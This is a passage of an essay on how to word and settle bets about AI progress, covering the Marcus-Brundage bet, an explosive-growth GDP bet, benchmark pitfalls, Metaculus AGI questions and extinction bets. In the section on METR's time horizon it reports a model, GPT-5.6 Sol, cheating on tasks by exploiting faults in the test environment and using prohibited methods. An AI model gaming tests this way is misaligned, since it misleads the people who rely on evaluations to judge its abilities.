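A more lenient judge could already count some of them. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that AI can handle large, easy-to-check software tasks about 20 times as long as METR's tests suggest. But that figure is for a 50% success rate, and the bet requires AI to succeed reliably. Anthropic's Fable model finished a Pokémon game, which a judge might accept as evidence that AI can learn the basics of a new game within hours. Another judge might reject it because people have been writing about Pokémon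 for decades, so the game may not have been new to the model.

Early forecasts favoured Marcus. In a January 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave him an 83% chance of winning. Forecasters on the site also gave a 99% chance that AI could reliably answer questions about novels before 2030, and a 90% chance that it could translate proofs. These forecasts are compatible because Brundage needs AI to complete eight tasks in three years, and at least one of them requires a masterpiece.

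Broad discretion suits this bet because no public statistic comes close to measuring general intelligence, and a panel can reject a system that meets the wording by a trick. Marcus and Brundage have to agree on the judges, and it would be better to do so early, because each will find it easier to tell which candidates would favour him as the deadline approaches. The panel could also publish a few practice rulings, on a borderline obituary or a program with one minor bug, so that both men know how strict it will be before its rulings decide the bet.

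### A bet on one statistic

On 14 August 2026, the economist Benjamin Moll proposed a bet on X about whether AI will soon cause explosive economic growth. Within two days, he and four others had agreed on the terms, which they recorded in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The philosopher William MacAskill put $10,000 on fast growth against Moll's $40,000. The AI researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each put up $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. Every bet has odds of 4 to 1, so both sides break even if the probability of fast growth is 20%.

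MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, is at least 15% above its previous peak. The peak is the highest level in any quarter that ended at least a year earlier. If *G*(*Q*) is real GDP per person in quarter *Q*, the condition is

*G*(*Q*) ≥ 1.15 × the highest *G*(*t*) for any quarter *t* up to *Q* − 4.

At a steady 2% a year, output per person takes about seven years to rise 15%. But growth that slow would never meet the bet's criterion, because each year's growth also raises the peak that output is measured against.

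Because output is compared with its previous peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count as growth. Suppose output per person falls from 100 to 85 in a slump and returns to 100 a year later. That is a 17.6% rise in one year, but it counts as zero growth under the agreed terms, and MacAskill's side would need output per person to reach 115. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes an earlier bet on world output in which Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders used the same comparison.

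Under another clause, only human beings count as population. If statisticians one day counted AI systems as people, and there were as many AIs as humans, output could double without changing the official GDP per person. The record of the negotiation links the rebound clause to a post by Moll and the population clause to one by MacAskill. Each clause protects the side of the man whose post it is linked to, which is a good reason to let both sides look for loopholes.

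The data can also change after publication. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, the US agency that calculates GDP, issues several estimates for each quarter, and without a rule the loser could refuse to pay until the next one. Under the terms, the bettor on fast growth wins as soon as any release shows a qualifying quarter, and later revisions don't reopen the bet. If a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors wait for the agency's third estimate for that quarter. This prevents most disputes over tiny differences, but it still treats similar estimates differently at the edge of the range. A first estimate of 15.6% settles the bet at once, even if the agency later cuts it to 14%, while a first estimate of 15.4% means waiting for two more estimates.

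Moll's side wins if no quarter has qualified by the agency's first estimate for the end of 2033, due in early 2034, unless that estimate is a close call. Alexander and Vitor had no rule about when their bet could end. They had set a test for one day in 2025, so it wasn't clear that a success in 2022 could win the bet.

If the agency abandons the series or the result is otherwise ambiguous, a neutral arbiter decides. The arbiter could try to reconstruct the figure from other data, because the bettors name the exact series and the price index used to adjust it for inflation. But they haven't yet chosen an arbiter. If they wait until a dispute starts, they will have to agree on one when both sides can guess how each candidate would rule, and perhaps during the most disruptive boom in history.

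Even with an arbiter, the statistic could fail to capture what the bettors disagree about. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) calls the disagreement genuine and important, and sides with Moll. But if output per person grew by 10% a year for three years, Americans would be 33% richer and Moll would still win, although most economists would be astonished. A wartime boom could win the bet for MacAskill, because the condition doesn't depend on what causes the growth. GDP also largely leaves out services people get free, including AI for many users. Barnett and Sanders partly guarded against faulty measurement by letting the fast-growth side win if either world output or world energy consumption exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak by 2043.

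### A checklist for the terms

When Marcus congratulated Alexander, he also asked whether Alexander wanted another bet, predicting that failures of compositionality would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. "Easy" is too vague to judge, but the earlier bets suggest what the two would need to specify. The last column of the table gives possible terms, under which Alexander would win if the model passed.

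| What to fix | What can go wrong | Possible terms for a new picture bet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which system | One side relies on a model that the other can't test | The best model anyone can pay to use on 1 December 2027, chosen by Alexander |
| How many attempts | Ten tries per prompt can let through a model that is right 10% of the time | One picture for each of 20 new prompts |
| What help | Someone changes "man" to "robot" to get round a restriction | No human editing or rewording, but the model may check and redraw its own work |
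| What cost | A proper test costs more than the stakes | At most $20 a picture |
| What reliability | "Reliably" can mean half the time or always | At least 16 of the 20 pictures correct |
| Whose evidence | Developers train on the prompts, or raters see what they expect to see | A neutral person writes the prompts that day, and five raters answer questions about each picture without seeing its prompt |
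| What happens if the source disappears | The judge can't be reached, or an agency stops publishing | Two reserve judges named in advance, and no payment if nobody can run the test by March 2028 |

On these terms, a model that draws 90% of such scenes correctly would pass about 96% of the time, and one that draws 60% correctly would pass about 5% of the time. The person who writes the prompts still has a lot of influence, since a five-legged dog is harder to draw than a cat in a hat. Marcus and Alexander could each submit a few sample prompts beforehand and ask the writer to aim for a difficulty between the two sets.

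Before signing, each side should describe a result that would lose it the bet even though it would still think it had been right. Moll might have described a rebound from a slump, and MacAskill a census that included AIs. If the other side agrees that the result would be unfair, they can add a clause while neither knows whom it will help. After that, any change should require both sides' written consent, and neither should announce a victory until the judge has ruled.

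## Benchmarks and forecasting-site questions as the test

For a new picture bet, Marcus and Alexander would have to find someone to write the prompts and five raters to judge the results. Most people who bet on AI avoid this work by using an existing test. They name a benchmark and a score, as Barnett and Besiroglu did, or agree to accept a forecasting site's answer to one of its questions.

Two people can settle a bet with an existing benchmark or forecasting-site question. An outsider with no money on the result wrote the rules and usually publishes the scores for free. Past scores show the trend, and a site such as Metaculus also offers a crowd forecast that can help the bettors set their odds. But the people who run these tests didn't design them to settle bets and can change them at any time. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, a post for the forecasting company Good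 Judgment, Hatch complains of prediction markets that resolve on a technicality unrelated to what everyone thought they were betting on.

### The software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple puzzle games whose rules the player must work out while playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day in September 2026. The difference came from the harness, the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets too long.

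| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Suppose two people had bet in July on whether the top score on the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard would pass 80% by the end of the year. The sceptic would still be ahead on the Standard harness. But ARC Prize decided in September to list results from both harnesses, which changed the meaning of "the top score" after the bet, so the believer could claim to have won.

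Each harness can be defended. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official harness discarded the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argues that these settings match how people use its models. ARC Prize wants one plain interface that treats every company's models alike, and believes a truly general AI should be able to cope with it.

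A bet on the most that AI can do should probably use the adapter, while a bet on how fast AI is improving needs the same harness throughout. Press reports mixed results from different harnesses. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

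"Human level" is also ambiguous on this benchmark. People can solve all the games, but the score depends on how few moves the player needs. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, so a model that scored 60% on them would beat the average tester but fall well short of a perfect score.

The number of attempts can decide a bet too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on 48 research-level mathematics problems. The model solved six problems (13%) in each run and eight different problems (17%) across both. A bet on whether it would reach 15% would depend on whether the terms allowed a second attempt at each problem.

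### What counts as a success

METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. It doesn't measure how long the AI can keep running. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR estimates the time horizon from over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

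When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. The model exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task prohibited. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
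| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

A bet that the model's time horizon would exceed 40 hours, a working week, would lose under the first rule and win under the other two. None of the three is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task hasn't shown whether it could have done the task honestly, so the first rule may understate its ability and the last probably overstates it. Leaving the attempts out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. The two higher estimates also far exceed the length of any task in the set.

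If the terms say only "METR's time horizon", most judges would probably use METR's usual rule. But METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, so the loser could argue that METR never really measured the model. This matters even for a threshold of eight hours, because the estimate of 11.3 hours is above it but the estimate's interval starts at five.

Bettors also depend on METR being free to publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information.

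### Faulty problems

Benchmarks can contain wrong answers, and the harder the problems are, the fewer people can spot them. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that a new version, released the next month, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

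The FrontierMath result was just above the 2025 survey's median forecast of 40%. It appears to be 118 correct answers on the 290 unpublished problems in the three easier tiers, where 40% would have been 116. A bet on a score above 40% would have won by two problems, and Epoch AI later found 128 faulty problems in the test.

Correcting the errors in FrontierMath raised scores across the board but left the models in much the same order, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The old version therefore favoured whoever had bet on a low score. A bet on which company's model would score higher would have been much safer.

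SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, had a similar fault. OpenAI helped make it a standard measure, then dropped it in February 2026 in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks, had tests that rejected correct programs. Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’* (2026) gives two main causes: some tests required a particular function name that the task description didn't mention, and others checked for features it didn't request.

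A model that solved every task correctly but failed all 82 of those tests would score 83.6%. That is below both the 85% in *AI 2027* and the 88% median in the 2025 survey, so a sceptic who bet against either figure had an advantage that neither side knew about. Some correct programs would have passed the faulty tests by luck, so the highest possible score was probably a little higher.

OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro. Models that scored about 70% on the old benchmark scored about 23% on the public part of the new one. If someone had bet that models would reach 60% on "SWE-bench Verified or its successor", the switch would have turned a winning position into a losing one, even though the models were the same.

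Naming the old benchmark would also have left some doubt. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still lists results, now with the label "Flawed", but they cover only the 484 tasks that work on its computers. Epoch AI also upgraded its harness in February 2026, so scores from before and after that month aren't strictly comparable.

### Scores that rise without the ability

A model can do well on a benchmark because it has already seen the answers, since the internet text used to train it may include the benchmark's problems and solutions. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a certain kind of task without having seen the answers, and has memorised the answers to a quarter of the tasks in the benchmark. It will score 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 70%, so someone who bet that it would score below 65% will lose, even though its real skill is below that threshold.

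This happened to some extent on SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI found that its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Google's Gemini could reproduce the exact fixes for some tasks. Memorisation is especially useful on the faulty tasks, because the official solution contains the function name that the test expects. Scores well above 84% may therefore partly reflect memorisation. But the drop to 23% on SWE-bench Pro doesn't measure its effect, because the new tasks may simply be harder.

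Keeping the problems secret helps, though someone usually has access. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had the statements and solutions of 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in the original hardest tier. That doesn't mean it trained on them, but a cautious sceptic could insist on using only the 20 that Epoch AI had held back. With so few problems, each is worth five percentage points, so luck affects the score more.

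Developers can also raise a score without seeing any of the test. If they train a model on thousands of tasks in the same format, it can improve much faster at that format than at the work the benchmark is meant to represent. This was Yudkowsky's worry about betting on a basket of benchmarks. Testing the model on new problems in the same format reveals memorisation but not this kind of training, because the model has become better at such problems. Bettors need other evidence to detect it, such as whether companies pay for the work.

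### Metaculus's questions on general AI

Many bettors want to bet on general intelligence, but a benchmark measures only one skill. Metaculus has two well-known questions on when general intelligence will arrive, which are convenient because each combines several tests and has years of crowd forecasts. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* lists the tests for the easier question, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the tests for the harder one.

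| | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation | Pass for a human in a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass for a human for two hours while judges try to unmask it |
| Knowledge and language | 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | 90% on average on MMLU, and at least 75% on every subject |
| Mathematics or programming | A score in mathematics that beats 75% of students on the SAT, a US college entrance exam | 90% on the interview-level problems in APPS, at the first attempt |
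| Game or physical task | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* with under 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions |
| Crowd median, late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |

The median forecasts for Metaculus's two AGI questions are more than five years apart (Anthony 2020, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*), so a bet on "AGI according to Metaculus" means little until the two sides say which question they mean. The title isn't a safe guide, because the easier question was originally about the first "Artificial General Intelligence system" and Metaculus had changed this to "weakly general AI" by 2023 (Metaculus 2023).

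Both questions require one "unified" system that can, for example, explain its answers or report on its progress, which is meant to exclude a bundle of separate programs. Critics point out that a company could still train a single network on exactly these tasks. The network would count as unified and could pass without being much good at anything else. Nobody appears to have done this, but a bettor who expects general AI to take decades could lose that way. The APPS test adds another risk, because Barnett found that incorrect programs could pass it.

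The opposite risk is that a question stays open long after AI has become general in any ordinary sense. An AI that could do every office job would not settle the harder question if it couldn't assemble the model Ferrari, so a bet on that question is partly a bet on robotics. Requiring success on all four tests also makes an early date less likely than any one test suggests. If an AI had an independent 80% chance of passing each test by a given date, its chance of passing all four by then would be about 41%.

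A developer may also see no reason to show that its model can play an old Atari game within 100 hours. In the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet on NO because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system. When that market opened, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was October 2025. By that month, the median had moved to October 2027. A sceptic who bet against the earlier date would have won, but we can't tell how much of the delay was due to AI's limits and how much to nobody attempting all four tests with one system.

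A credible statement by the developers is enough to resolve the questions, even without a demonstration, and the question's author and two experts he chooses can settle a dispute by majority vote. The official date is then the day someone first described the system publicly, even if the vote comes much later. If the experts decide in 2030 that a system announced in 2028 had qualified, a bet on "by the end of 2028" has no clear winner unless the terms say whether such backdating counts.

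### Grilo's offer

Vasco Grilo (2025), in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, offered people with short timelines a $10,000 bet at even odds, adjusted for inflation. He pays if a Metaculus question about superintelligent AI resolves unambiguously by the end of 2028, and the other side pays him if it hasn't resolved by then. The question defines superintelligence as an AI that can do anything people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best of them, or can design other systems that can.

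That test is very demanding, so a narrow system would have little chance of passing it by a trick. But Grilo's question is about how many months will pass between weakly general AI and superintelligence. A commenter, fergusq, pointed out that if nobody can agree on when weakly general AI arrived, the question may not resolve clearly even after superintelligence arrives. Grilo answered that an ambiguous resolution would cancel the bet, which he considered neutral.

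Cancelling the bet if the question resolves ambiguously puts someone who expects superintelligence soon at a disadvantage, because ambiguity matters mainly in the cases where he would have won. Suppose he gives superintelligence a 60% chance by the end of 2028. If it does arrive, he expects a 75% chance that Metaculus resolves the question clearly in time, a 10% chance that it resolves ambiguously and a 15% chance that the question is still open. Overall, he has a 45% chance of winning, a 6% chance of a cancelled bet and a 49% chance of losing. He therefore expects to lose $400, whereas he would expect to gain $2,000 if the question always resolved correctly and on time. Grilo offered to agree on a later date, which would fix part of this problem.

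Metaculus could also reword the question or close it. Grilo was willing to add a clause that cancels the bet if the criteria change, unless both sides agree to continue under the new ones. This stops either side from being held to a question it never accepted, but it also lets whoever is losing cancel over a trivial change in wording. If the believer's chance of winning had dropped to 10% by mid-2028, he would expect to lose $8,000, and cancelling would spare him that loss. Grilo could do the same if superintelligence looked certain.

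A better clause would include the question's full text as it stands on the day of signing and name a judge to apply that text. The judge would then treat Metaculus's resolution as strong evidence, but later edits to the question would not affect the bet.

### Safeguards

Suppose two people want to bet in October 2026 on whether any AI will score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2027. They should specify the test conditions: the Standard harness, the set of games that ARC Prize keeps off its public site, any level of reasoning effort, and perhaps a limit of $50,000 per run. They should also agree to count only ARC Prize's own score, since a company can choose settings that suit its model.

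The parties also need to agree on which version of the benchmark to use and what happens if it turns out to be faulty. Always using the version from the day they signed is simple, but on FrontierMath it would have meant paying out based on wrong answers. They could instead accept a corrected score for the same model if the publisher releases one within 90 days of the deadline. A new benchmark shouldn't count as a correction, even if it has a similar name.

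Using several measures protects bettors against a fault in any one. If each of three measures has an independent 15% chance of giving the wrong result, a bet settled by any two that agree will be settled wrongly only about 6% of the time. The measures should be of different kinds, because three coding benchmarks could all be misleading for the same reason. A time horizon, a mathematics score and a company's revenue from AI would be a better mix.

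A margin around the threshold keeps one or two problems from deciding the bet. The bettors could cancel the bet if the score falls between 87% and 93%, or wait for a second run, much as the growth bettors wait for a later estimate when output is close to their 15% line. But a small error could still change the result near the edge of the margin. With $100 a side, they could instead let the payment change gradually, so that the sceptic wins $100 at 80% or below, nobody pays at 90%, and the believer wins $100 at 100%. A one-point error would then move the payment by $10, instead of the $200 it could move by crossing a single threshold. The bettors would still need to name the set-up, because no reasonable margin would have covered the 37 points between Astra's two scores.

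Finally, they need a fallback in case ARC Prize stops testing models. If ARC Prize allows it, a neutral person could run a saved copy of the test, and the two sides would share the cost up to an agreed limit. If nobody can do this within six months of the deadline, the bet is off. The judge should decide whether that condition is met, because by then at least one side will probably want to cancel.

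## Stakes, payment and what the odds reveal

A bet with unambiguous terms can still be a poor use of money. When Nathan Helm-Burger risked $1,500 to win $500 by 2030, a reader of Barnett and Besiroglu objected that winning would earn only 33% on money locked up for eight years. That is less than 4% a year even for someone certain of winning, who could expect more from an index fund.

### What waiting costs

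*Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* works out this cost for Long Bets, the Long Now Foundation's public registry of wagers. Both sides hand over equal stakes for at least two years, and the winner's charity gets the pot. The essay assumes the money grows by 3% a year in the registry's fund, when it could have grown by 7% in the stock market.

Take a stake of $100 for seven years. In shares it would grow to 100 × 1.07⁷ = $160.58. In the fund, the pot of $200 grows to 200 × 1.03⁷ = $245.97, but the bettor's charity receives it only if he wins. He therefore breaks even at a probability of

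*p* = 160.58 / 245.97 = 65%,

instead of the usual 50%. If the fund pays no interest, he needs 80%.

| Length of an even bet | Break-even if the stakes earn 3% | Break-even if the stakes earn nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 54% | 57% |
| 7 years | 65% | 80% |
| 10 years | 73% | 98% |
| 18 years | 99% | no probability is high enough |

Both sides bear this cost. For the seven-year bet at 3% to be worthwhile, the believer must think the event more than 65% likely and the sceptic must think it less than 35% likely, so people who disagree only moderately have no reason to bet. Long odds make this worse for whoever risks more. Someone who deposits $400 to win $100 over the same seven years does worse than he would have done in shares, even if he is certain to win the bet.

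The bettors can reduce the cost by investing the stakes better. Warren Buffett bet in 2008 that an index fund would beat a selection of hedge funds, and the stakes went into Treasury bonds and later into shares of his company, Berkshire Hathaway. Bettors can also avoid the cost by keeping their money until one of them has lost. A bet at even odds then breaks even at a probability of 50% again, but the winner has to trust the loser to pay.

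Inflation matters less if nobody pays until the end, because it shrinks both possible payments equally. At 3% a year, $100 buys about $81 worth of goods after seven years, so the bet becomes smaller but no less fair. An inflation clause preserves the bet's real value. The bet on explosive growth adjusts payments for inflation, but no third party holds the stakes in escrow. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a 20-year bet that also adjusts for inflation and requires payment as soon as the result is clear.

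### Betting on the end of the world

Someone who bets that AI will kill everyone can't collect if he is right. A milder form of the problem affects bets on any drastic change. *Bets on an Extreme Future* points out that savings could lose their meaning in an extreme utopia or dystopia as well as after extinction. Suppose someone betting on such a change expects a dollar to be worth only a quarter as much to him once AI does most of the work. For him, risking $100 to win $100 is like risking $100 to win $25, so he needs an 80% chance of winning to break even.

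The usual way to bet on extinction is to pay the pessimist at the start. Under the arrangement described in *Betting on bad futures*, she keeps the money if the world ends and otherwise returns it with interest and a penalty for being wrong. Caplan (2017) made such a bet with Yudkowsky, paying him $100 upfront. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Doubling the money in 13 years is a real return of 5.5% a year, and Caplan called the deal mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that.

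Vasco Grilo made a larger bet of this kind in 2024 with Greg Colbourn, who thought human-level AI was at most five years away and would probably kill everyone. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) gives the terms:

- Grilo paid €10,000 at the start to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports.
- If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they pay €20,000, multiplied by the rise in US consumer prices between April 2024 and December 2027.
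- The payment is due in January 2028 and goes to Grilo or an organisation he chooses.
- If Grilo can't choose, for instance because he has died, the money goes to the last organisation he named, which at the time was the animal charity The Humane League.

Although the title mentions AI, the condition for repayment doesn't. A pandemic that killed everyone would also cancel the debt.

Let *s* be the probability that people survive and Colbourn pays. Ignoring interest, Grilo gives up €10,000 for an expected €20,000 × *s*, so he breaks even at *s* = 50%. But he could have invested the money for the 3.67 years until repayment. He assumed that shares would return 5% a year after inflation, which raises the figure to

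*s* = (10,000 × 1.05³·⁶⁷) / 20,000 = 60%.

Grilo put the risk of extinction at about one in ten million a year but expected to get only 90% of the possible benefit, so nearly all his doubt was about whether he would be paid. Colbourn's median date for extinction was slightly after January 2028, so he put the chance of survival until then at a little over 50% and, ignoring interest, expected to lose a little.

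Zach Stein-Perlman objected that Colbourn could have borrowed the money more cheaply. If everyone dies, nobody repays a bank loan either, so the chance of extinction makes no difference to which deal is better. Doubling the money in 3.67 years is equivalent to an interest rate of about 21% a year above inflation. Colbourn replied that he had no stable income and couldn't get a bank loan. Loans against his cryptocurrency cost about 10%, but the rate could rise and he might lose the collateral. He also thought that PauseAI could do more than twice as much good with the money in 2024 as in 2028, and he wanted to show publicly that he was serious.

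Prepayment puts the whole risk of default on the optimist, and escrow can't easily remove it. If Colbourn had locked up €20,000 as security for the €10,000, he would have had less money to use than before the bet. He considered offering his house as security for other bets, but had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract. Donations made trust easier, since Grilo was used to giving away thousands of euros a year.

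bruce (2025), in *Legal template for conditional gift deed*, tried a different legal form. He gave $5,000 to PauseAI US, and Colbourn separately promised him $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, adjusted for inflation, if more than a billion people are alive on each date. The deed may be easier to enforce than a wager, though bruce doesn't claim that it certainly is. Splitting the repayment also gives the lender an earlier warning if the borrower can't pay.

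Colbourn has since accepted worse terms than Yudkowsky did. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports paying him $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky had 13 years to repay double, while Colbourn has less than four, so his implied interest rate is at least 19% a year. Caplan is getting a higher return for taking the optimist's side even though AI has advanced faster than most people expected.

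A pessimist could instead bet that governments will do something that makes survival more likely, such as halting the construction of data centres. If he wins, he expects to live long enough to spend the money. But this tests his view of politics, and others would learn little from it about how dangerous he thinks AI is.

### Besiroglu's two-year contracts

Bets that run for decades need a way to pay out sooner. Tamay Besiroglu proposed one in *Tamay's Shortform* (2022). The bettors agree on a long-term proposition and a starting price, and can periodically settle according to how their opinions have changed. He and Barnett later offered this arrangement to their opponents, with two-year periods.

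Imagine a contract that pays $1,000 if AI does most office work by 2045. The believer buys it at a probability of 40%, so the starting price is $400. The contract then works as follows:

1. After two years, each gives a trusted intermediary his current probability, and the intermediary announces both at once. Say the believer reports 70% and the sceptic 30%.
2. Either of them can now end the bet at the average, 50%. The contract is worth $500, and the sceptic pays the believer the $100 increase.
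3. Each must also accept a further bet at the probability he has just reported, on whichever side the other chooses.
4. If they don't settle, they repeat the process two years later, until they do or the proposition resolves.

At each settlement, one side pays the other the change in the contract's value, so neither has to lock up money until 2045. A believer who expects disaster can also collect while money is still useful, provided the evidence moves his opponent towards his view before then.

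The third step discourages lying. If the believer reports 90% instead of 70%, the average rises to 60% and he collects another $100. But the sceptic can make him buy a further contract at 90%. If that contract pays $500, the believer spends $450 on something he thinks is worth $350, which cancels his gain. The further bet must therefore be more than half the size of the original to make lying unprofitable, assuming he holds it to the end. Besiroglu asked only that it be "a non-trivial fraction" of the existing bet.

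One reader, MichaelStJules, noticed that one bettor can end up paying the other even if neither has changed his mind. The two may have believed 70% and 30% from the beginning, and then the believer collects $100 because the starting price favoured him. Besiroglu answered that a bettor who gets favourable odds does better in any bet. Starting at the midpoint of their true beliefs would avoid the payment, but the bettors would have to reveal those beliefs first.

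Another reader, Dagon, asked why two people who disagree about something untestable should get closer to the truth in a few years. He would rather find a short-term question on which their theories differ, though Christiano and Yudkowsky's months of searching show how hard that can be. MichaelStJules suggested betting on how the price in a large market, or a Metaculus forecast, will move. Such a bet seems safer to me than relying on two committed opponents to report their opinions, although it still pays out on a change of opinion rather than on an event.

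### What an accepted bet shows

Remmelt (2025) offered to bet that the AI market would crash within a year, in *Who wants to bet me $25k at 1:7 odds*. If it did, he wanted $25,000 to fund people campaigning to restrict the weakened AI companies. If it didn't, he would pay one-eighth of that sum, or $3,125. His break-even probability was 3,125/28,125, or 11%, slightly below the 12.5% that odds of 1 to 7 imply.

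Readers disagreed about what the offer revealed. One called it bullish, because he thought tariffs and the risk of recession already put the chance of a general market crash above one in seven. He thought someone who expected AI to do badly should have offered better odds. Another answered that a bettor who thinks a crash is likely should still ask for the best odds he can get. Remmelt said this was how he had approached it. He had elsewhere guessed a 40% chance of a crash that year, but without precise criteria, and he expected to lower the figure once he had some.

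Marcus Abramovitch (not the AI critic Gary Marcus) took up the challenge on different terms. Remmelt now risks $5,000 to win $25,000, so the bet breaks even at 5,000/30,000, or about 17%. Remmelt wins if at least two of these three things happen by the end of 2026:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter from the third of 2025 to the last of 2026.

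The bet was still open in early October 2026, but Remmelt has almost certainly lost. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, and Fortune reported in August 2026 that Nvidia's data-centre revenue had reached $89 billion in a single quarter. Both figures would have to fall by about 90% or more to meet the criteria. Share prices don't count, so Remmelt could lose even if they halved.

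Remmelt put the chance of a crash on these terms at about 25%, and Abramovitch put it at about 4%. On those figures, Remmelt's expected gain was $2,500 and Abramovitch's was $3,800. The odds alone show only that Remmelt's estimate was probably above 17% and Abramovitch's probably below it, since Abramovitch would have taken the same side at 16% or at zero.

Even these bounds assume that a dollar is worth the same whatever happens. Remmelt wanted the money for campaigning after a crash, when he thought the companies would be easier to restrict. If he valued a dollar twice as much after a crash, he would break even at a crash probability of 5/(5 + 50), or 9%. Publicity can also lower the break-even probability. If Colbourn had valued the attention from his bet with Grilo at €5,000, he would have broken even, ignoring interest, at a 25% chance of extinction instead of 50%.

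The odds a bettor accepts don't always reflect their beliefs. Yudkowsky explained in a comment on Caplan's post that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016 while Caplan kept winning his. He had joked about using Caplan's luck to save the world by betting against its survival. He cautioned that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance on my part".

### Objections to betting

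Betting favours people who can afford to lose. Colbourn was willing to bet up to $250,000, while a reader who liked bruce's arrangement could manage only half its size. This difference doesn't show that Colbourn was a hundred times as sure. Bettors can partly correct for differences in wealth by each staking the same share of their income, or by staking credibility, as Christiano and Yudkowsky did over the Mathematical Olympiad.

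Betting favours confident people, who aren't always the best forecasters, and a long list of wins can mislead. A reader of Caplan imagined betting ten economists $100 each that the dollar wouldn't suffer hyperinflation. He would probably win all ten bets without showing much skill. Ted Sanders, who later made his own bet on economic growth, joked that Caplan's talent was for finding people who make bad bets. Anyone judging a bettor's record therefore needs to know the odds and who the opponents were, as well as the number of wins. But betting does at least make confident people lose money when they're wrong, which ordinary punditry rarely does.

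Small stakes may achieve little except publicity. One reader mocked Caplan and Yudkowsky for proving their sincerity on "the most weighty matters" with sums that were trivial compared with their incomes. Colbourn agreed that size mattered, and said he chose €10,000 partly because the smaller bet already existed. A critic of Colbourn's bet worried that people who accept bad odds for publicity make all bets less informative, but Colbourn had stated his motive openly, so readers could allow for it. The economist Scott Sumner thought Caplan and Yudkowsky's bet was just a loan, but that it was fine if the point was to put two prominent people's predictions on record.

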